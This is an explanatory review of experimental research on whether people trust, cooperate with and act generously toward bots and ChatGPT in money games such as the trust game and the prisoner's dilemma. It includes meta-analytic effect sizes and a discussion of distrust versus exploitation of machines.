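# Trust and Prosocial Behaviour Toward Conversational and Collaborative Bots

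## What do researchers measure when they ask whether people trust or help a machine?

Research on trust and prosocial behaviour toward bots examines how people treat an artificial partner when they have something at stake, usually money. A bot is a program or robot that takes the place of a partner in an interaction, such as a computer player with a fixed list of moves, a talking robot, or a chatbot that runs on a large language model (a system that learned to produce text from a very large amount of human writing). Prosocial behaviour is voluntary action that benefits another party, such as sharing money or helping. Thielmann, Böhm and colleagues (2021), in *Economic Games*, add that the person usually gives something up to do it.

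Most of the evidence comes from experimental economics, where people make choices involving real money. Some comes from social biology, which studies how cooperation evolved and which hormones and brain systems support it. *Cooperation* (Mathew, 2026) defines cooperation as an action in which an individual bears a cost to benefit others, and biologists have long wondered why natural selection allows it. Cooperation with a machine is even more puzzling, since a program has no hunger, no offspring and, in most experiments, no use for money.

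### Four things that people call trust

Psychologists who study automation usually use "trust" to mean relying on a machine's competence, as a driver does when letting a car steer itself. They treat it as an attitude that governs how far a person depends on a system. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, describe the usual ways to measure it. Researchers ask people to rate their trust on a questionnaire, or they watch whether people follow a system's recommendations, hand decisions over to it and check its work less often. A few record skin conductance or brain activity. People can rely on a machine too much (misuse) or too little (disuse).

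Risking money on a partner's goodwill differs from relying on a car, because the partner, unlike the car, can decide to cheat by keeping the money. Hancock, Kessler and colleagues (2023), in *How and why humans trust*, found that definitions of trust differ across disciplines but share a core, a willingness to be vulnerable to another party. Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer, in *Trust versus Rationality*, start from a definition that adds the expectation that the other party means well or will behave well. Trust is therefore making oneself vulnerable to a partner in the expectation that the partner will act well. Behavioural trust is the trust people show in their choices, and subjective trust is the trust they report in ratings. The two can differ, and Dunning and colleagues warn that the thoughts, feelings and actions that make up trust may not cohere even within one person.

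Repaying a kindness is a form of reciprocity, which means returning a partner's kind or unkind act even though doing so leaves oneself worse off. Repaying involves no trust, because the person who repays moves last and the partner cannot take advantage of them afterward. Giving with nothing in return goes further than reciprocity, because the partner has done nothing to earn the gift and cannot respond to it.

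One person can easily score high on one of these four measures and low on another. Someone might readily follow a navigation app and bet money that a computer player will share its winnings, but then keep all the money when it is their turn to share with the computer. A headline that people "trust AI" or "don't trust AI" could be based on any of the four, and researchers use the games below to distinguish them.

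### The trust game

In a trust game, one player takes a risk and the other decides whether to repay it. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) used a version in which each player has two options. The first player can stop, which gives both players 30 points, or go on. If the first player goes on, the second player chooses either 70 points each or 100 for herself and 0 for the first player. Each point was worth two cents, so the second player chose between $1.40 each and $2.00 for herself alone.

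A first player who goes on shows trust in the strict sense, because she gives up a certain 30 points for a result that depends entirely on the second player. If she cares only about her own average earnings, going on is worthwhile when she thinks the chance of sharing is above 30/70, or about 43%. The second player faces no uncertainty, since she knows that the first player has already taken a risk that benefits her and that sharing will leave her with 70 points instead of 100. Her choice therefore measures reciprocity if she shares and exploitation if she takes the 100.

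Game theory, the mathematical study of such choices, predicts that two players who want only money will finish with 30 each, when they could have had 70 each. The second player would take the 100, so a first player who foresees this stops at once.

*Trust, reciprocity, and social history* (Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe, 1995) introduced the older and more common version, in which the first player decides how much to send and the experimenter triples it. Suppose both players start with $10 and the first player sends $5. The second player receives $15 and may return any part of it. Thielmann and colleagues report that people typically send about half of what they have and get back about 37% of the tripled sum, which in this case is $5.55. The first player ends with $10.55 and the second with $19.45. Their combined money grows from $20 to $30, but nearly all of the gain goes to the second player,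 who took no risk. If the second player had returned nothing, the first would have finished with $5.

Sending money in this game is a poor investment. The sender breaks even only when a third of the tripled money comes back, and Ashraf et al. (2006), in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness*, point out that senders lost money on average in the original experiment and in many later ones. People may send money out of generosity, which researchers test for by comparing the amounts with those in a matching game where no money can come back. Dunning and colleagues argue instead that people trust strangers largely because they feel they ought to, much as they feel obliged to be polite. If that is right, trust in a bot depends partly on whether people think they owe it this courtesy, not only on how reliable they think it is.

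The first player's choice is also ambiguous. Going on is kind to the second player, but it is also the best move for anyone who expects her to share, so she may doubt that it was a kindness. Karpus and colleagues designed a three-step game called Reciprocity to remove this doubt. The first player can stop or go on, and if he goes on, the second player has the same choice. If both go on, the first player chooses between two stars each and four for himself with none for his partner. Each star is worth 50 cents. The second player could have secured two stars by stopping, so going on risks a loss with no chance of extra profit. Her choice to go on is therefore clearly a favour, and a first player who then takes all four stars is exploiting it.

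### The other games

Most of the remaining games have no fixed order of moves. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players choose at the same time, without talking, whether to cooperate or defect (act selfishly). Karpus and colleagues matched its payoffs to those of their trust game and added two related games, chicken and the stag hunt. Each cell of the table gives a player's own points first and the partner's second.

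| Game | Both cooperate | Only you cooperate | Only you defect | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 70, 70 | 0, 100 | 100, 0 | 30, 30 |
| Chicken | 70, 70 | 20, 100 | 100, 20 | 0, 0 |
| Stag hunt | 100, 100 | 0, 50 | 50, 0 | 50, 50 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player earns 30 points more by defecting, whatever the partner does. Defecting earns 100 instead of 70 if the partner cooperates, and 30 instead of 0 if the partner defects. But if both players defect, they get 30 each instead of the 70 each they would get by cooperating. A person may defect out of greed or out of fear that the partner will defect, and researchers cannot tell which from the choice alone.

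In chicken, players can still gain by exploiting a cooperative partner, but both get their worst result if both defect. A player who expects the partner to defect does better to cooperate and get 20 than to defect and get nothing. Defection is therefore hard to explain as self-protection.

In the stag hunt, a player whose partner cooperates earns 100 by cooperating and only 50 by defecting, so a player who expects cooperation has no selfish reason to defect. Players may still defect because they doubt their partner, or because they want to finish ahead even if it means earning less. Karpus and colleagues included the game to find out whether people simply want to beat machines.

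In the dictator game, the standard measure of generosity, one player divides a sum with a recipient who has no say. Thielmann and colleagues report that people give 30% of the sum on average, with about a third keeping everything and another third giving half or more.

In the ultimatum game, the responder can refuse the proposer's offer, leaving both players with nothing. Proposers offer around 40%. Responders almost never refuse offers of that size and almost always refuse offers below 10%. A person who turns down $1 out of $10 gives up a dollar to deprive the proposer of nine, which is a form of negative reciprocity. Researchers can test whether people still do this when a computer makes the low offer.

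The public goods game extends the prisoner's dilemma to a group. In one version, four players start with $10 each, and the experimenter doubles whatever they put into a common pot and divides it equally among them. If all four put in everything, each ends with $20. If one keeps her $10 while the others contribute everything, she ends with $25 and they get $15 each, because each dollar in the pot returns only 50 cents to the person who contributed it. People contribute about 40% of their money on average, according to Thielmann and colleagues, but contributions usually collapse over repeated rounds as free-riding spreads, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Bots can join as ordinary members, so the game is useful for studying teams of people and bots.

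### Money, single encounters and comprehension tests

People can say on a questionnaire that they would treat a robot fairly without giving anything up. In a game with real stakes, fairness can cost them money, and Thielmann and colleagues argue that this makes their choices less influenced by the wish to look good. The stakes are often low, though. Karpus and colleagues paid 50 cents for taking part and a bonus of at most $2.00, so their results describe how people behave when fairness costs them less than a dollar or so.

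Playing only once matters because repetition gives selfish people a reason to cooperate. In 1979 the political scientist Robert Axelrod held a tournament for computer strategies that played the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the winner among the 14 entries was tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move. A person who plays many rounds against such a program earns more by cooperating with it, and may do so without caring about it. A one-shot game with an anonymous partner removes that motive. Berg and colleagues designed their experiment to exclude reputation, binding contracts and threats of punishment for the same reason. But one-shot games are somewhat unlike ordinary life, where people mostly deal with the same assistant or robot many times.

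Researchers use comprehension tests because some people give money away after misunderstanding the rules, and an experimenter could mistake this for kindness to machines. The confusion is easier to notice when the partner is a computer, since it is unclear what someone who gives money to a computer is trying to achieve. Earlier reports of gifts to computers had suggested that ordinary giving might also be confusion, so Nielsen, Thielmann and colleagues (2021) had people play dictator and public goods games with either humans or a computer.

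The check can exclude many people. Karpus and colleagues asked people to work out the earnings from two example outcomes, gave them two attempts, and turned away those who failed. Of the 5,618 people who logged in, 2,713 (48%) failed the tests, some of them probably automated programs, and another 927 gave up or found no partner. The results come from the 1,975 who finished. They are more attentive than the general public, and attentive people may treat bots more calculatingly than others do.

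Karpus and colleagues also asked most players to predict what their partner would do and to say how sure they were. These predictions distinguish players who defected because they expected their partner to defect from those who expected cooperation and took advantage of it. The team did not pay for accurate predictions. If it had, a player could have cooperated but predicted defection as insurance, and the prediction would not have shown what the player expected.

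### The human baseline

A cooperation rate with a bot is hard to interpret on its own. In the studies that Thielmann and colleagues review, people cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma 47% of the time on average, but rates in individual studies range from 5% to 97%, depending on the payoffs and whether the players can talk, among other things. An experiment therefore needs a second group that plays the same game with a human partner. The machine penalty is how much less people cooperate with a partner they believe to be a machine than with one they believe to be human.

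For a fair comparison, the human and machine partners should differ as little as possible in other respects. Karpus and colleagues first recorded how often people cooperated with one another in each game, then had their program cooperate at the same rates. People sometimes wait in a virtual lobby for a human partner, so the team also added delays of two or ten seconds for participants paired with the program. Some differences remain, including that only a human partner takes the winnings home. People may cooperate less with a program for that reason as much as because of any feeling about machines.

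The best picture of how people treat one another when no machine is involved comes from a survey of people in 125 countries, conducted through the Gallup World Poll in 2021 and 2022 and reported in *Homo cooperans* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2026). Each respondent chose between $100 and $70, or comparable sums in local currency. If the respondent and an unknown partner from the same country both took the smaller amount, the researchers would donate $400 to fight global warming. If only one of them did, that person lost $30 and nothing was donated. The choice counted for respondents drawn at random, although in some countries it was hypothetical. About two-thirds of the 101,123 people in the analysis cooperated. Their beliefs about what others would do, their sense of what people ought to do, and their own preferences all shaped the decision.

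That figure shows that most people cooperate with an anonymous stranger in most of the world's cultures, not only among Western students. Subtracting a bot experiment's result from it would be a mistake, because the donation goes to a cause rather than to the partner, and for anyone who values the $400 gift at more than $30, the game works like a stag hunt, in which cooperation is the best response to cooperation. The right comparison for a machine penalty is always the human-partner group in the same experiment.

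### What kind of machine?

"Computer partner" has meant very different things over the years. Many experiments used scripted players, which follow a rule fixed in advance, such as tit for tat, a set list of offers, or a random choice weighted to match human behaviour, as in the program of Karpus and colleagues. A script gives the experimenter complete control, but it cannot respond to anything its author did not foresee.

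Learning algorithms adapt to their partner over many rounds, so researchers can only study them meaningfully in repeated games. Bazazi et al. (2025, *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*) note that researchers now use the prisoner's dilemma to study both how such algorithms come to cooperate and how willing people are to cooperate with them. Robots add a body and sometimes a voice, and Karpus and colleagues mention a 2021 experiment in which a talking robot, openly presented as a robot, achieved more efficient cooperation with people than people achieved with each other, although people still cooperated with it less than with other humans.

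In other studies, a hidden person supplies the moves or words that the participant believes come from a computer. Researchers call this a Wizard of Oz design. It lets them test reactions to abilities that no machine yet has, and change whether the partner is labelled a human or a machine while keeping its behaviour the same. Many experimental economists refuse to use the design because it requires deception, and participants who expect to be deceived stop believing the instructions.

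Large language models are the newest partners and the only ones that can hold an open conversation, make promises and explain their actions. They are closer to the assistants people use, but harder to control in an experiment because the same model may answer two participants differently.

The date of an experiment matters even when the partner is only a line of text on a screen. Karpus and colleagues collected their data in 2019 and 2020 and told participants that they faced "artificial intelligence software that makes its own choices." Participants had to imagine what that might be, more than two years before ChatGPT gave hundreds of millions of people a concrete idea of it. People given the same description now may well behave differently.

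### Comparing results with Hedges' g

One experiment reports dollars sent, another the share of people who cooperate, a third a rating from one to seven. To put them on a common scale, researchers divide the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals spread around their group's average. Hedges' g is this ratio with a small correction for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate it:

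g = (average with humans − average with bots) / pooled standard deviation × (1 − 3 / (4(n₁ + n₂ − 2) − 1))

n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in the two groups, and the pooled standard deviation combines the spread of both. Suppose 20 people send an average of $5.00 to a human partner, 20 others send an average of $4.00 to a bot, and the standard deviation in each group is $2.50. The raw ratio is 1.00 / 2.50 = 0.40. The correction factor is 1 − 3/151, or about 0.98, so g is 0.39.

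By convention, a g of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If the amounts follow a bell curve, a g of 0.39 means that the average person with a human partner sends more than about 65% of the people with a bot partner do, so the two groups overlap heavily. With only 20 people in each group, the estimate is very imprecise, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 1.0. This imprecision is why small experiments on bots so often seem to contradict one another and why reviewers pool them.

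Researchers can put yes-or-no choices on the same scale by using odds. If 50% of people cooperate with a human and 40% with a bot, the odds of cooperating are 1.5 times as high with the human, and a standard conversion turns that into an effect of about 0.22. A gap of ten percentage points near the middle of the range therefore counts as a small effect statistically, though it could matter to a company whose delivery robots met with it at every crossing.

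## Do people treat machines as well as they treat other people?

People are less generous to machines than to other people, but on average they trust both about equally. Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2026) found this in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses*, which pooled two decades of experiments comparing machine and human partners. But in some large individual experiments, including one with ChatGPT, people also trusted machines less and cooperated with them less.

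### The pooled experiments

Zhou and colleagues conducted a meta-analysis, which averages the results of many experiments and gives more weight to the more precise ones. In February 2024 they searched four databases for peer-reviewed experiments, published since 2000, in which adults dealt one-to-one with a machine or a person. From 11,456 records they identified 162 studies that met their conditions, and 146 of these had data they could pool. The studies were mostly small, with a median of about 116 participants, and about a third took place in the United States.

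The machine and the human had to do the same job equally well. In one experiment, participants gave an impromptu speech and then heard feedback from either a robot or a person. Both evaluators followed the same script and stood equally tall, and the human evaluator practised speaking at the robot's pace. Zhou and colleagues let the machine and the human look and sound different, because participants would not have believed that a robot with a human face and voice was a robot.

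They then sorted everything the experimenters had measured into 23 types of response and pooled each type separately. Five concern trust and kindness. A negative g means people showed less of the response with a machine than with a human.

| Response | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial behaviour | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 | 9 |
| Moral engagement | −0.38 | −0.48 to −0.27 | 8 |
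| Behavioural trust | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 | 18 |
| Subjective trust | −0.11 | −0.23 to 0.01 | 25 |
| Strategic economic behaviour | −0.09 | −0.18 to 0.01 | 13 |

The gap in prosocial behaviour is medium to large (g = −0.65). If generosity follows a bell curve, the average person with a human partner is more generous than about 74% of people with a machine partner. For example, people shared less with machines in dictator games and took less account of a machine's point of view when working on a joint task. Moral engagement, which covers moral acts, moral intentions and feelings of guilt, was also weaker toward machines.

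The average difference in behavioural trust, which includes taking risks on a partner and relying on one under uncertainty, is close to zero. Zhou and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit two hypotheses, here a difference and no difference. The behavioural trust data fit no difference about 13 times as well as a difference, and the strategic data about 4 times as well. For subjective trust, the ratio is less than 3, which they regard as ambiguous, so people may well rate machines as slightly less trustworthy.

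About 61% of the variation in the behavioural trust results reflects real differences between experiments, and the rest is due to chance. Some experiments probably did find less trust in machines and others more, so whether the partner is a person or a machine may matter in some cases even though the average difference is near zero.

The prosocial figure rests on only nine studies. Their results agree fairly well, and the figure held when outliers were removed. But Zhou and colleagues tested for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print striking results and leave out null ones, only where they had at least ten studies, so they did not check the figures for prosocial behaviour and moral engagement. They also included no unpublished work, which might have corrected those figures. People are probably less generous to machines, but the gap could be smaller than 0.65.

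The data also stop in early 2024, and no study of generative AI met the conditions for inclusion. Most of the machines were fixed programs, older learning algorithms or people pretending to be machines. Zhou and colleagues expect that people may come to see language models as warmer and more capable partners, but doubt that people will treat them more generously, because generosity may depend on what people think a machine is rather than how well it behaves. They cannot test this prediction with their data.

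People show bots some kindness, though less than they show other people. Brogan's *Humans protect AI bots from playtime exclusion, finds Imperial study* describes an experiment with a virtual ball game in which participants sided with a bot that the other players had left out. Zhou and colleagues, some of whom ran that experiment, point out that people compensate more strongly when a human is excluded.

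### Equal performance, unequal ratings

Although the machines performed as well as the humans, people rated them as less competent (g = −0.46) and less likeable (−0.35), and held them less responsible for what happened (−0.51). A preprint of the same review, *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025), reports that the competence gap was larger when the human and machine partners looked different (−0.61) than when they looked the same (−0.17, not distinguishable from zero).

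People also judge machines more harshly when they only imagine them. In studies where participants imagined an encounter from a short description, they rated the machine far lower than the human on qualities such as empathy and attention to their needs (−0.71). In studies with a live encounter, there was almost no difference (0.08). Surveys about hypothetical robots may therefore exaggerate how badly people think of real ones. Zhou and colleagues could not make the same comparison for prosocial behaviour because they had too few studies and the results varied too little.

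### ChatGPT in five games

Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, ran a much larger experiment with a real language model. They recruited 2,905 people online to play five games for money, with ChatGPT sometimes deciding in place of one of the players. The replaced player still kept the winnings, so treating ChatGPT badly cost a person money. Another 647 people tried to tell ChatGPT's decisions from human ones. The team used the 30 January 2023 version of ChatGPT, two months after its release.

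The games were an ultimatum game over 10 units of money, a trust game, a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt and a coordination game. In the trust game the first player could send 2 units, which the experimenters tripled, and the second player could return any part of the 6. In the coordination game both players picked one of five planets, and each earned 5 units if they picked the same one and 2 if they did not. Most people chose Earth. Both players always earned the same amount in this game, so neither had a reason to be selfish, and each only had to guess what the other would pick.

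The team varied how ChatGPT came to make a decision and whether the other player knew:

- **Random replacement:** ChatGPT took over with a probability of 50%. The other player made two choices, one to use against a human and one to use against ChatGPT.
- **Open delegation:** The player could choose to hand the decision to ChatGPT. The other player again made one choice for each case.
- **Undisclosed delegation:** The player could hand over the decision in secret. The other player made a single choice without knowing who was deciding.

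In half the groups, players could also personalise ChatGPT, making six treatments in all. Everyone played every game in both positions, with and without ChatGPT's support, and learned nothing about other players' choices until the end.

The next table compares people's choices against a known human with their choices against ChatGPT, combining random replacement and open delegation. The last column converts each gap to Hedges' g.

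| Decision | Against a human | Against ChatGPT | Approximate g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send money in the trust game | 74% | 62% | −0.31 |
| Amount returned in the trust game, out of 6 | 2.55 | 2.35 | −0.14 |
| Cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% | −0.16 |
| Cooperate in the stag hunt | 76% | 70% | −0.17 |
| Pick the most popular planet | 69% | 60% | −0.22 |
| Offer in the ultimatum game, out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 | −0.20 |
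| Lowest offer accepted, out of 10 | 4.12 | 4.17 | 0.03 |

People treated ChatGPT worse than they treated humans in all five games. Each difference is too consistent to be chance, but most are small. The largest is in trust, where the share of people who risked sending money was 12 percentage points lower with ChatGPT. The smallest is in the lowest offer people would accept, which was very slightly higher from ChatGPT than from a human. Nearly half of participants had already used ChatGPT, but this experience made no reliable difference.

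Dvorak and colleagues combined the seven decisions into an index of how much people's choices contributed to earnings. When chance determined whether ChatGPT took over, the index was 0.69 against humans and 0.65 against ChatGPT. When the other player chose whether to delegate, it was 0.71 against humans who decided for themselves and 0.63 against ChatGPT. People did not seem to be punishing players for delegating. A separate index of kindness toward ChatGPT was almost the same whether a player had delegated (0.53) or chance had intervened (0.55), and the difference was not statistically reliable.

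When delegation was secret, the loss disappeared. The earnings index was 0.71, as high as with a known human, even though participants expected other players to delegate and ChatGPT made 41% of the decisions. Participants who were unsure whether their partner was human behaved as if it was. This suggests a conflict between honest disclosure and cooperation.

### Personalising ChatGPT and handing decisions to it

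To personalise ChatGPT, players answered seven either-or questions about themselves, such as whether they preferred fairness to efficiency, or selfishness to altruism. The experimenters then told ChatGPT to act like a person with those preferences, and the other player knew this. People might treat ChatGPT better if it represented a particular person.

Personalising ChatGPT did not lead players to treat it better. In the groups with random replacement, the earnings index against ChatGPT was 0.66 with personalisation and 0.65 without it. Players also did not delegate more to the personalised version (39% against 40%). They thought it resembled its owner somewhat better than the ordinary version did, rating the match at 1.94 rather than 1.54 on a scale from 0 to 4, but even the higher rating is no better than neutral. Personalisation based on seven questions captures little about a person,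 so a system that had learned from someone's past choices might do better.

Players were willing to let ChatGPT decide for them, delegating 38% of their decisions when the other player would find out and 41% when the other player would not. When the other player would find out, they delegated 51% of the decisions about whether to trust but only 24% of those in the stag hunt, where they may have feared that ChatGPT would fail to cooperate. These rates probably overstate people's confidence in ChatGPT, because players who delegated did not have to write a short justification.

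People's fear about the stag hunt was unfounded, because ChatGPT always cooperated. A player earned 8 units by cooperating with it and only 5 by defecting, so the 30% who defected gave up 3 units each. ChatGPT also always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, and in the ultimatum game it made higher offers than people did and accepted lower ones. People had better reason to doubt it in the coordination game, where it rarely picked Earth, and in the trust game, where it often returned little. Its decisions raised average earnings in the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and the ultimatum game, even though people treated it worse than they treated one another.

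The design may have enlarged the gaps, because each participant recorded a choice for a human and a choice for ChatGPT side by side. Using each person as their own control makes the comparison very precise, but presenting the two cases together also suggests to participants that their choices should differ. Participants who met only one kind of partner might have thought less about which kind it was.

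### Repaying a bot's trust

Upadhyaya and Galizzi avoided that problem by assigning each participant either a human or a bot as a partner. For *In bot we trust?* (2023), they had 539 people play the second move of the trust game that Karpus and colleagues had used. Participants learned that the first player had trusted them, then chose between 70 points each and 100 for themselves alone. A lottery selected which players were paid, at two pence per point.

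With a human partner, 58% of participants shared, compared with 42% with a bot. This gap of about 16 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 8 to 24) corresponds to a g of about −0.36. The gap stayed at 15 or 16 points when Upadhyaya and Galizzi controlled for age, gender, religion, and experience with bots and game theory.

Participants also filled in a personality questionnaire, to help show who treats bots worse. One trait it measured was Honesty-Humility, the tendency to be sincere and fair and to avoid taking advantage of others. A person who scored one point higher on its five-point scale was about 11 percentage points more likely to share. For Agreeableness, which involves patience and forgiveness, the figure was about 7 points. Openness and Extraversion made no reliable difference. None of the four traits reliably changed the size of the gap between humans and bots, and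 neither did general attitudes to AI.

Upadhyaya and Galizzi's data are too weak to establish their conclusion that personality plays the same part with bots as with people. They chose their sample size to detect the overall gap between how people treat bots and humans, and detecting a difference in a trait's effect takes many more participants. In their statistical model, Honesty-Humility has an effect of 0.30 with human partners, and the estimated change in that effect with bots has a 95% interval from about −0.37 to 0.35. The trait could therefore matter about twice as much with bots or not at all. They also cite an experiment by Nielsen, Thielmann and colleagues that provides weak evidence that the trait matters less with machines. People high in Honesty-Humility gave more in a dictator game to both humans and a computer, but the correlation was 0.21 for humans and 0.11 for the computer.

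More surprisingly, people who welcome AI were no more likely to repay a bot than people who dislike it. Hostility to AI, at least the kind a questionnaire can detect, is therefore a poor explanation for the gap. Upadhyaya and Galizzi suggest that people who have nothing against AI in general may still take advantage of it when they get the chance.

### Why the experiments and the average seem to disagree

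These two experiments found less cooperation with machines, but the pooled figure for strategic economic behaviour is close to zero. Reviewers have noticed similar disagreements for years. Upadhyaya and Galizzi quote a 2021 review by the economist Christoph March, who concluded that people can cooperate with computer players as much as with each other, depending on what they know about the computer players. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) likewise describes a literature in which AI neither consistently weakens nor strengthens cooperation.

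Much of the conflict comes from confusing whether a difference exists with how big it is. The pooled estimate of −0.09 corresponds to about 4 percentage points when around half of people cooperate, and its interval extends to about 8 points. Dvorak and colleagues found gaps in the prisoner's dilemma (7 points) and the stag hunt that both fall inside that interval. They could detect a difference that an experiment with 116 people would usually miss, because nearly 2,000 people made choices with both kinds of partner. The numbers are compatible, although a newspaper could report one result as "people cooperate less with AI" and the other as "no difference".

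Size cannot explain everything, because Upadhyaya and Galizzi's gap is about four times the pooled strategic estimate. The mixture of games in the pool may explain some of the rest. Zhou and colleagues define strategic economic behaviour as choices in which players anticipate and react to each other, with profit, reciprocity, trust and fairness as possible motives. This definition covers generous offers, wary refusals and shrewd attempts to earn more. They classify sharing in dictator games as prosocial behaviour, so the strategic category, which has the smaller gap, lacks the purest test of generosity. Repaying a favour could reasonably go in either category.

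Results within the strategic category vary only modestly. Real differences between experiments account for about 32% of the variation, and the test for such differences is not statistically significant. If the category combined games with large gaps and games with none, the results should vary widely. A test on 13 studies could easily miss some differences, but there is no sign that the average hides large gaps.

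People may treat machines well when they benefit from doing so. In a dictator game, generosity costs the player money, so anyone who does not care about the machine keeps the money. In many strategic games, however, even a selfish player has a reason to be generous or cooperate. A proposer in the ultimatum game has a selfish reason to make a decent offer, since the responder may reject a bad one. In the stag hunt that Dvorak and colleagues used, a player who cares only about money should cooperate whenever the partner is more than 50% likely to do so. People with no goodwill toward machines could therefore cooperate with them in such games as often as they do with humans.

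This fits the contrast between the −0.65 for prosocial behaviour and the −0.09 for strategic behaviour. It also fits Upadhyaya and Galizzi's result, because their participants could only lose money by sharing. It does not fit the pattern across Dvorak and colleagues' games. Returning money is the purest act of goodwill in their experiment, yet the gap there was only −0.14, perhaps because a human received the money. The gap was larger in the coordination game, where the selfish choice is also the cooperative one, and largest in the decision to trust.

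Whether the machine behaves like a person helps to explain these exceptions. Zhou and colleagues included only experiments in which it did. Dvorak and colleagues' participants had to guess how ChatGPT would play, and it played quite differently from a person. Someone who doubts that ChatGPT will pick Earth has less reason to pick Earth, and someone who doubts that it will return money has less reason to send any. Such doubts could reduce coordination and trust without any ill will, and would explain why the decision to trust fell by 12 points in their experiment when the pooled gap in behavioural trust is nearly zero. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation*, report something similar for groups whose members saw only the group's combined result. Cooperation followed what the group did, and the labels "human" and "AI" did not predict it.

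People repaid bots less often than they repaid humans in Upadhyaya and Galizzi's experiment, even though participants knew that both had made the same trusting choice. Neither partner had another move, so uncertainty about what the partner would do next cannot explain the difference.

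## When people cooperate less with a machine, do they distrust it or exploit it?

People may cooperate less with a machine because they expect it to be selfish, or because they expect it to cooperate and see a chance to profit. In experiments with an unnamed "AI", they mostly expected cooperation and took advantage of it. With ChatGPT, distrust also contributed. The two problems need different remedies, because proof that a machine reliably cooperates would reassure people who distrust it but would also make it safer to exploit.

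Karpus and colleagues tested both explanations in nine experiments. If distrust is the explanation, people expect less cooperation from AI than from humans and defect to protect themselves. This was plausible because, in earlier research, people seemed to mistrust forecasting algorithms even after seeing the algorithms make better forecasts than they did.

The rival hypothesis, algorithm exploitation, is that people who expect a partner to cooperate take advantage of that partner more often when it is a machine than when it is a person. Karpus and colleagues give the example of a driver deciding whether to let another car merge. The driver might give way to avoid an angry look or a feeling of guilt, but neither is much of a concern if the other car is self-driving and empty.

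Distrust and exploitation would both reduce cooperation with machines, so a cooperation rate alone cannot show which is the cause. If people distrust the machine, they should expect it to cooperate less than a human would and avoid risking money on its choices. If they exploit it, they should expect it to cooperate as much as a human would, and treat it worse than a human only when they can gain at its expense.

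The table shows what American participants did in five games and, where the team asked, what they predicted their partner would do.

| Decision | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with AI | Expected a human to cooperate | Expected AI to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, first player | 74% | 78% | 56% | 55% |
| Trust game, second player | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
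| Chicken | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
| Stag hunt | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |
| Reciprocity, opening move | 86% | 91% | not asked | not asked |
| Reciprocity, final move | 43% | 22% | not asked | not asked |

### Trusting a machine and repaying one

The trust game best separates the hypotheses, because only the first player has to trust and only the second can exploit. First players trusted the AI as often as they trusted humans. Second players shared with a human partner in 75% of cases and with an AI in 34%. They had expected both kinds of partner to trust them, and they chose after learning that the partner had done so. Their choice no longer depended on trusting the partner, and taking the larger payoff earned them an extra 60 cents.

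A yes-or-no prediction is a rough measure of trust. Many first players went on even though they predicted that their partner would keep everything. Among those who made this prediction, 23 of 43 went on with a human and 31 of 46 with an AI, so they did not hold back more with the AI. Some may have put the chance of sharing a little below one half, which is still high enough to justify the risk. Others may have wanted to be kind.

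Trusting the other player earns more points on average than stopping only if that player shares more than about 43% of the time. Humans shared with other humans 75% of the time, so a human who trusted another human earned about 53 points on average (0.75 × 70). They shared with machines 34% of the time, so a machine that trusted a human earned about 24 points (0.34 × 70), less than the 30 it would have earned by stopping. People were right to trust the AI, because Karpus and colleagues had programmed it to share as often as humans do, but a machine built to maximise its own points should not have trusted them.

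Exploiting machines can hurt people too. The two players earn 140 points between them if the second player shares, 100 if she takes everything and 60 if the first player stops. Karpus and colleagues warn that machines that learn from dealing with people may come to expect less cooperation and offer less in return. In this game, such a machine would stop at once, and its human partner would get 30 points instead of 70 or 100.

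### Games in which both players choose at once

In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation fell from 49% with humans to 36% with AI. People also expected cooperation slightly less often from AI, though that difference could be due to chance. If they had acted on their expectations the same way with both partners, cooperation would have fallen only to about 45%. Distrust therefore accounts for at most about 4 of the 13 percentage points. Most of the rest comes from people who expected their partner to cooperate, of whom 71% cooperated with a human and 54% with an AI.

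Chicken provides a sharper test, because a selfish player who becomes more suspicious should cooperate more. If p is the chance that the partner cooperates, a player earns 70p + 20(1 − p) on average by cooperating and 100p by defecting, so defecting earns more only when p is above 40%. Participants predicted about as much cooperation from AI as from humans, yet cooperated less often with AI (56% against 69%). Among those who expected cooperation, the rates were 57% with AI and 73% with humans.

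In the stag hunt, few people gave up 50 points just to finish ahead of a machine. Of those who expected their partner to cooperate, 91% cooperated with the AI and 98% with a human. Karpus and colleagues attribute this small gap to people being less confident in their predictions about the AI, which is a weak sign of distrust.

The statistical evidence is much stronger in the trust game than in these other games. Karpus and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which can detect a difference in only one direction and so require less evidence for significance. With the more common two-tailed tests, the gaps in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken would both narrowly miss significance (p = 0.055 and 0.051). The gap between second players in the trust game is large enough to be significant with either test.

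### Changing the description and removing doubt about motives

Participants in the first four experiments may have expected human-like cooperation because they read in the instructions that the AI "is being developed to be sensitive to outcomes of its decisions" much as humans are. In 2020, Karpus and colleagues ran four more experiments with 636 people. Half did not see this description, while the other half saw it and also learned that the AI's earnings would go to the institution it represented. Neither group expected less cooperation from the AI than from a human, and both still exploited it in the trust game.

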